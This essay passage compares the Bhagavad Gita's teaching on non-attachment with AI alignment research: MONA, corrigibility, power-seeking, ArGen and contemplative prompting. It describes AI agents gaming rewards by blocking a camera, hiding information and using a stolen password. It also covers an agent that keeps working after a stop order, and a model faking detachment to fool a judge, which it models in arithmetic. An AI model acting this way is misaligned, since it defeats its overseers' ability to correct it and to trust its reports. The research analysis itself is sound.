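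The last setting was a simple grid in which an agent earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead put one block in front of the camera, then pushed both blocks into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended.

In another loan experiment, which bears directly on the Gita, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each case and used the outcome as the approval. The agent went back to hiding nationality in the tone. Judging each step by its results brought the cheating back, even though the agent still optimized only one step at a time.

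MONA still gives the agent a fruit to pursue, which is approval. Krishna criticizes this motive too, saying at 17.18 that austerity performed to win respect belongs to *rajas*, the quality of passion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to manipulate the person who approves its steps, and that the method does nothing to prevent single-step cheating, such as flattering a user. The method also changes only what training encourages, so a model with some other reason to cheat could still do so.

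MONA also limits what an agent can learn. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played move 37 in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, experts first thought it was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. In early 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the AI systems of that time, because people could still detect and correct most cheating.

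### Obedience and duty

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, would make corrigibility the agent's only goal. If an agent also wants to cure cancer, that goal will give it reasons to avoid being stopped. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes an agent that wants only for its principal, the person responsible for it, to be able to understand, correct and stop it. The agent does a job because the principal asked, so it has no reason to continue once the principal tells it to stop.

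They count it as a failure of corrigibility if the agent is told to throw away all the food in the pantry and gives the unexpired cans to a food bank, or if it refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. But they also propose technical limits on some harmful actions, no matter who orders them, and training for the people who give the orders.

Potham and Harms report no experiments on their proposal. They plan to train models of 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters for corrigibility and test whether the trait persists in larger models. They also suggest that a partly corrigible agent might help its principal make it more corrigible. Harms used to compare this to a ball rolling into a basin, but he has dropped the comparison because a small gain in corrigibility might require a very different system. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he called the approach "extremely dangerous"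 and said that slowing down AI development would be wiser.

A desireless agent might obey the stop order or disable the switch, depending on its duty. It isn't attached to the outcome, so the difference between 0.95 and 0.70 no longer decides what it does. An agent whose duty is to serve the operator stops at once and doesn't mind leaving the job unfinished. But if its duty is to finish the job, the stop order is an obstacle, and the Gita gives it grounds to carry on, since Krishna says at 18.48 that nobody should abandon the work natural to them, even if it is flawed.

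A defender could reply that a duty to finish a job normally depends on whoever assigned it, so a builder has no duty to go on building after the client cancels. That is true of most jobs, but some duties are owed to people other than whoever assigned the work. A surgeon should not walk away from an open wound because a hospital manager tells her to stop. An AI with a similar duty to patients could conclude, perhaps wrongly, that it should keep working when its operators tell it to stop.

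The story of the Gita gives corrigibility mixed support. Arjuna wants to stand down, and Krishna argues against it. At 18.63, after his teaching, Krishna tells Arjuna to reflect on it fully and then do as he wishes. At 18.73 Arjuna says his doubts are gone and he will do as Krishna says. He accepts correction, but only after he has questioned it at length and Krishna has left the choice to him. A corrigible agent, by contrast, should stop when told, whether or not it is convinced.

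Verse 18.66 comes closer to Harms's proposal. Krishna tells Arjuna to give up all duties and take refuge in him alone, which sounds much like having deference as a single goal. But Arjuna has good reason to defer, because he believes Krishna is God and knows better than he does. Designers want a corrigible AI to defer to people who make mistakes, even when the AI is more capable than they are, because its own goals may be wrong in ways it can't see. The Gita gives no argument for that kind of deference.

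### Do virtuous agents seek power?

LessWrong users have debated a similar question about virtue. In *is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue driven agents*, posted in April 2025, mattmacdermott accepts that agents concerned only with outcomes will tend to seek power, but doubts that this holds for an agent that tries to embody a trait, such as being a good friend, because taking over the world is not obviously the best way to be one. Such an agent might plan a birthday party and choose its actions by their results, but only because a good friend would throw one.

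One commenter answered that power would also help an agent behave virtuously. For example, an agent devoted to equality could seize power and impose equality. Another reader replied that the agent is supposed to take the virtuous action now, not maximize virtue. Mattmacdermott thought this was the central question. A virtuous agent might work hard to become more virtuous later, or it might just act well now, and the original post gave no reason to expect one over the other.

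In one example from the discussion, an agent's virtue is to report events accurately. If it maximizes the match between events and reports, it can improve its record by changing the events, for instance by preventing anything that is hard to describe. An agent that simply writes down what happens has no reason to interfere with events.

Virtue alone doesn't stop an agent from becoming attached to its own good conduct, and such an agent might want power to preserve its future virtue. Krishna's advice against attachment to the fruits of action, if an agent could follow it, would apply to that future virtue as well. The agent would report today's events without trying to secure its record for next year.

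Other objections apply equally to the desireless agent. One commenter argued that maximization is a general method for turning intelligence into the pursuit of a goal, but nobody has a general method for turning it into virtuous action. Programmers can write separate rules for the situations a loyal friend might face, and those rules would not lead the agent to seek power, but they would not cover new situations. Another commenter pointed out that the part of the agent that plans the party must keep serving the virtue, and that ensuring this is as hard as building an AI that does a limited task safely. If the task is very difficult, such as defending the world against a hostile AI, taking power may be the easiest way to do it. Mattmacdermott replied that the virtue might limit which plans the agent considers, but admitted that the idea needed a more detailed account of how such an agent would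 work.

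## Objections to the ideal and the replies to them

### A calm agent with the wrong duty

The economist Amartya Sen has long defended Arjuna against Krishna. Arjuna asks how good can come from killing so many people. As Sen reads it in *The Argumentative Indian* (2005), Krishna answers that a warrior with a just cause must fight whatever the consequences. The poet T. S. Eliot put this advice as "Not fare well, / But fare forward". Sen replies that there is still a powerful case for faring well, and points out that the Mahabharata ends with the land in ruins after Arjuna's side has won. In an Outlook interview, *I Prefer To Fight Today's Battles*, he says only that Krishna was wrong to dismiss Arjuna's doubts as he did. He doesn't conclude that Arjuna should have refused to fight.

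Sen's objection concerned war and public life, but it applies easily to machines. Suppose a government gives an AI agent the duty of stopping welfare payments to any account that a fraud filter flags, and the filter wrongly flags everyone who has recently moved house. A detached agent would stop payments to thousands of honest people without malice or cheating. If it also believed that it had no responsibility for results, it would never check whether those people were frauds. An agent attached to achieving a low fraud figure would do the same damage and might also hide the complaints, so detachment removes the motive for concealment but does not correct the bad instruction.

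Desireless action might also remove distress that serves as a warning. Arjuna questions his duty because the thought of the battle makes him tremble, and a teaching that calms this kind of distress is useful to anyone who wants people to carry out terrible orders. Das wonders how Mohandas Gandhi and Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, could both have found inspiration in the Gita. He says that Himmler quoted it when training SS officers, and that Gandhi quoted it to volunteers in the campaign for Indian independence. Das cites no historian for this, and quoting a book doesn't prove that someone lives by it. Still, evenness in success and failure would have been useful to followers of either man.

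Sen's other example is less convincing. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the team that built the atomic bomb, recalled Krishna's words at the first test in 1945. He later said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and build it, and argue about what to do with it only after it works. Sen treats this as a case of faring forward. But technical success is itself a result, and a scientist who can't resist pursuing it is attached to it. The example works better as a warning to AI developers about attachment than as an objection to Krishna's teaching.

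Anderson (2012), in *Sen and the Bhagavad Gita*, argues that Sen misreads both Arjuna and Krishna. If Arjuna left, the battle would go ahead without him, his army would lose, and at least as many people would die under a worse ruler. This is a good argument against deserting alone, but as Carpenter points out, Arjuna wants his whole side to give up its claim to the kingdom so that nobody has to fight. That might have saved a great many lives, so his concern for consequences is more reasonable than Anderson allows.

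Anderson also doubts that Arjuna is reasoning at all, since he is in tears and asks Krishna to correct him. An upset person can still have a good argument, but Arjuna's request for help is a useful model for an agent that doubts its instructions, which could ask someone with less at stake. The welfare agent would first need something to make it doubt its instructions.

Carpenter suggests that detachment could help here, because people with no interest in a reward can see more clearly what they ought to do. An official whose bonus depends on the fraud figure will be slow to notice that the filter is broken. But detachment does nothing for an agent whose only standard is the instruction itself. The agent must already have some idea of what welfare payments are for.

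*Lokasamgraha*, the welfare of the world, could be that standard. An agent that acted for the world's welfare would have to find out what happened to the people it cut off. Majithia (2015) goes further and reads the Gita as showing what an impartial form of consequentialism would need in order to work consistently. As a goal for a powerful AI, though, the welfare of the world is so broad that it could justify taking control of almost anything. It would be safer as a check on an assigned duty. If the duty seemed to be hurting people, the agent would stop and report the problem rather than try to improve the world by its own methods. This is more cautious than Krishna's advice, since he tells the wise to work for the world's welfare themselves.

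Gandhi answered that detachment leads to non-violence. He read the battle as a struggle between good and evil inside each person. In the introduction to his translation of the Gita, he argued that people lie and use violence to get something they want, so anyone who gives up the fruit of action is no longer tempted to do either. He admitted that, taken literally, the text lets a warrior renounce the fruit and go on fighting. His argument fits an agent that cheats because it can't accept failure. But an AI with bad instructions is more like a soldier who kills on orders and doesn't care who wins, and the argument doesn't fit that case.

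Gandhi's account of results is more helpful, because he wrote that giving up the fruit does not mean indifference to the outcome, and that a worker must know what to expect from an action and how to bring it about. The welfare agent can therefore check 200 of the accounts it has suspended, find that 150 belong to honest people, and halt the remaining suspensions. It may do this more readily than an attached agent, because it has no stake in the fraud figure. A detached agent need not overlook the harm it does, though its duty must still come from elsewhere.

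Sen offers an alternative to detachment. As Anderson explains, Sen wants people to judge "comprehensive outcomes", which include how a result came about, who brought it about and how those people were related. An AI agent that judged this way would count its use of a stolen password as a bad part of the outcome, which would discourage a lot of cheating without requiring non-attachment. But the agent would still weigh using the password against the benefits, so a large enough benefit could justify it, whereas an agent that simply kept to its role would not make that calculation.

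### Whether a machine has anything to renounce

In his essay for AI and Faith, Varshney distinguishes two capacities and says humans have both. *Kartṛtva* is the capacity to think and act as a doer. *Bhoktṛtva* is the capacity to experience the fruits of action, which makes someone a "vulnerable feeler", in his words. He attributes only *kartṛtva* to AI agents.

Varshney's reason comes from Advaita Vedānta, in which the mind and intellect are subtle matter, distinct from consciousness. In living things, the intellect reflects consciousness like a polished mirror, whereas a rock has a dull surface and reflects nothing. He compares an AI system to a rock with a reflection painted on it. The distinction has a basis in the Gita at 13.20, where Krishna attributes doing to nature and the experience of pleasure and pain to the self, and on this view a machine is only nature.

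Swami Sarvapriyananda, a monk who leads the Vedanta Society of New York, takes a similar view. *Monk Explores AI's Potential, Warns Of Its Deeper Implications* (Mohan, 2026), a November report on one of his talks, opens with the line "AI is intelligent but not conscious". At a summit in Delhi the month before, he argued that being able to solve problems does not establish subjective experience, according to EconoTimes' *Swami Sarvapriyananda Says AI Skills Do Not Prove Consciousness* (2026). He also said that people should treat AI as a person, but that this does not imply consciousness in the human sense, as IANS reported in *AI could be humanity's 4th great ego shock* (2026).

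One could object that if a machine cannot enjoy success or suffer from failure, it has no fruit to give up, so asking it to renounce the fruit would make no sense. Neither Varshney nor Sarvapriyananda makes this argument against desireless machines.

The trouble with this argument is that machines without feelings can still behave as if they were attached. In Gray Swan's tests, some AI agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks in more than half of their runs. If Sarvapriyananda is right, they felt nothing, but a deleted file is just as much of a problem for the team that needed it. Many philosophers would reject the Vedantic account and say that the right kind of information processing is enough for consciousness, but the behavior needs correcting either way.

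A defender of the ideal can therefore give attachment a functional meaning. In a person, attachment involves both a feeling and a pattern of behavior. A machine can have the pattern, and researchers could measure it. They would give an agent two versions of a task, one that it can finish honestly and one that it can't, with the same opportunity to cheat in both. Its attachment to finishing would be

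*A* = P(cheats | honest success is impossible) − P(cheats | honest success is possible).

If the agent cheated in 42% of runs when it couldn't succeed honestly and 2% when it could, *A* would be 0.40. A detached agent would score close to zero, but so would an agent that cheated in 30% of runs whether or not it could succeed honestly, or one that gave up at the first difficulty. The researchers would therefore have to report both cheating rates and measure how hard the agent tried. They couldn't tell from a single average cheating rate whether the agent cheated to avoid failure or for some other reason.

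The functional meaning leaves out much of what matters to Krishna, since a machine that experiences nothing has no use for liberation. It could behave like a karma yogi without practising karma yoga. That behaviour is good enough for safety, but the ideal is harder to teach to a machine without feelings. People who cling to results suffer, and may discover that letting go is a relief. The machine would never discover this, so its developers would have to train it to behave that way.

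### Rewarding the appearance of detachment

Training a model to be detached creates a problem that Krishna did not have with Arjuna. The developer would have to reward signs of detachment, and the model might learn only to produce those signs.

Take again the agent that could raise its chance of finishing from 90% to 99% by using an administrator's password. Suppose finishing is worth 1, and a judge adds a bonus *b* when the agent seems detached. The judge withholds the bonus if it catches the agent using the password, which it does with probability *q*. The average rewards are:

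- an agent that really is detached: 0.90 + *b*
- an agent that pretends: 0.99 + (1 − *q*)*b*

Training favors real detachment only if *qb*, the judge's chance of catching the pretender multiplied by the bonus, is greater than 0.09. With a bonus of 0.2, the judge would have to catch the pretender more than 45% of the time. A bigger bonus lowers the required detection rate, but no bonus will discourage a kind of cheating that the judge never catches.

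In *ArGen*, Kapil Madan (2025) describes training a medical information assistant, MedGuide-AI, on principles from the Gita. It was built from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. The model wrote six answers to each of about 6,000 invented health questions, and Google's Gemini model scored them. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, then made the higher-scoring answers in each group more likely.

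Each answer received a score for Ahimsa (avoiding harm), Dharma (staying within the assistant's medical role) and helpfulness. The total reward was

*R* = *P*(scope) × (*λ*₁ Ahimsa + *λ*₂ Dharma + *λ*₃ Helpfulness) + *P*(severity).

The scope factor *P*(scope) is 1 for an answer that stays within medicine and falls to 0 for one that leaves it completely. *P*(severity) subtracts up to 1 for serious violations. The weights *λ* set how much each score counts. In one place Madan gives Ahimsa a weight of 0.4 and each of the others 0.3, but elsewhere he gives the 0.4 to Dharma. In one example, a user with a persistent cough also asks about a phone plan. The original model gave financial advice, while the trained one addressed the cough and politely declined the rest.

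Madan tested the models on 100 difficult medical scenarios, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. The average Dharma score rose 70.9%, from 0.564 to 0.964, and the share of answers that broke the scope rule fell from 34% to 4%. The Ahimsa score rose 5.2%. Helpfulness fell 7.4% when Claude scored it but rose 7.8% when Gemini did. Gemini had also supplied the training scores.

These figures come from the best of 15 saved versions of the model, which makes the method look slightly better than it is. A more typical version had a combined score of 0.783, compared with 0.795 for the best and 0.636 for the original model, so most of the improvement does not depend on choosing the best version.

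None of ArGen's reward terms measures non-attachment. "Dharma" there means keeping to the subject, and the model learns it by ordinary training for a higher score. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to stay within a role, which is one part of svadharma, but not whether it would stay there if offered a reward for leaving. A tester could have the user promise a top rating in return for off-topic advice on the phone plan, and see whether the model gives that advice more often than without the promise.

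Madan calls the translation of philosophical ideas into rules for a machine "inherently reductive", and offers the paper's reading of the Sanskrit terms as one interpretation for a narrow purpose. The caution is justified, since MedGuide-AI's dharma of avoiding the subject of phone plans is a far less serious duty than Arjuna's, which is to fight a war that horrifies him.

Madan also says that further research must establish whether the model has learned the ideas of duty and safety or just fragile rules about keywords. The choice of judge adds to this uncertainty, because language models that grade answers tend to mark down expressions of doubt, such as advice to consult a doctor, which the Ahimsa score is supposed to reward. A judge of detachment could have similar biases, and the model would learn to satisfy them.

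Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues tried prompting instead of training in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (2025), also titled *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to reflect on four Buddhist principles: mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care. They then tested it on AILuminate, a benchmark of how safely models respond to hazardous requests. The prompts improved its performance, particularly when they combined the principles. The researchers describe this as a pilot test.

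Emptiness is the principle closest to non-attachment. It means treating goals, beliefs and values as approximate and dependent on context, which Laukkonen and colleagues hope will stop an AI from fixating on a goal. Krishna, by contrast, wants Arjuna to be certain of his duty and to let go only of the result. An agent that treated its instructions as approximate might notice sooner that the fraud filter was wrong, but it might also treat a ban on using other people's passwords as approximate.

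The benchmark results are weak evidence of either kind of detachment. A model can refuse a dangerous request without being detached, and any reminder to think about ethics might have made GPT-4o more careful. Because the combined prompts worked best, it is also hard to attribute the improvement to emptiness. The experiment did not reward the model for seeming detached, but the prompts told it what attitude to adopt, and AILuminate scores what a model writes. Researchers would still have to test what the model does when it is about to fail at a task and could succeed by cheating.

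The best reply to the worry about pretence is to ensure that an agent gains nothing by pretending. Developers could leave the outcome of a task out of the reward, as in the MONA method, so that the stolen password adds nothing to the agent's reward. They could also ignore what an agent writes about accepting failure and check whether it cheats in situations that differ from its training and that it doesn't recognize as tests. If *A* stayed low across many such situations while the agent kept working hard, that would be good evidence of real detachment. Neither ArGen nor the Buddhist prompts produced such evidence. Until someone produces it, training for detachment carries a risk of its own, because people may give more access to an agent that sounds calm about failing.
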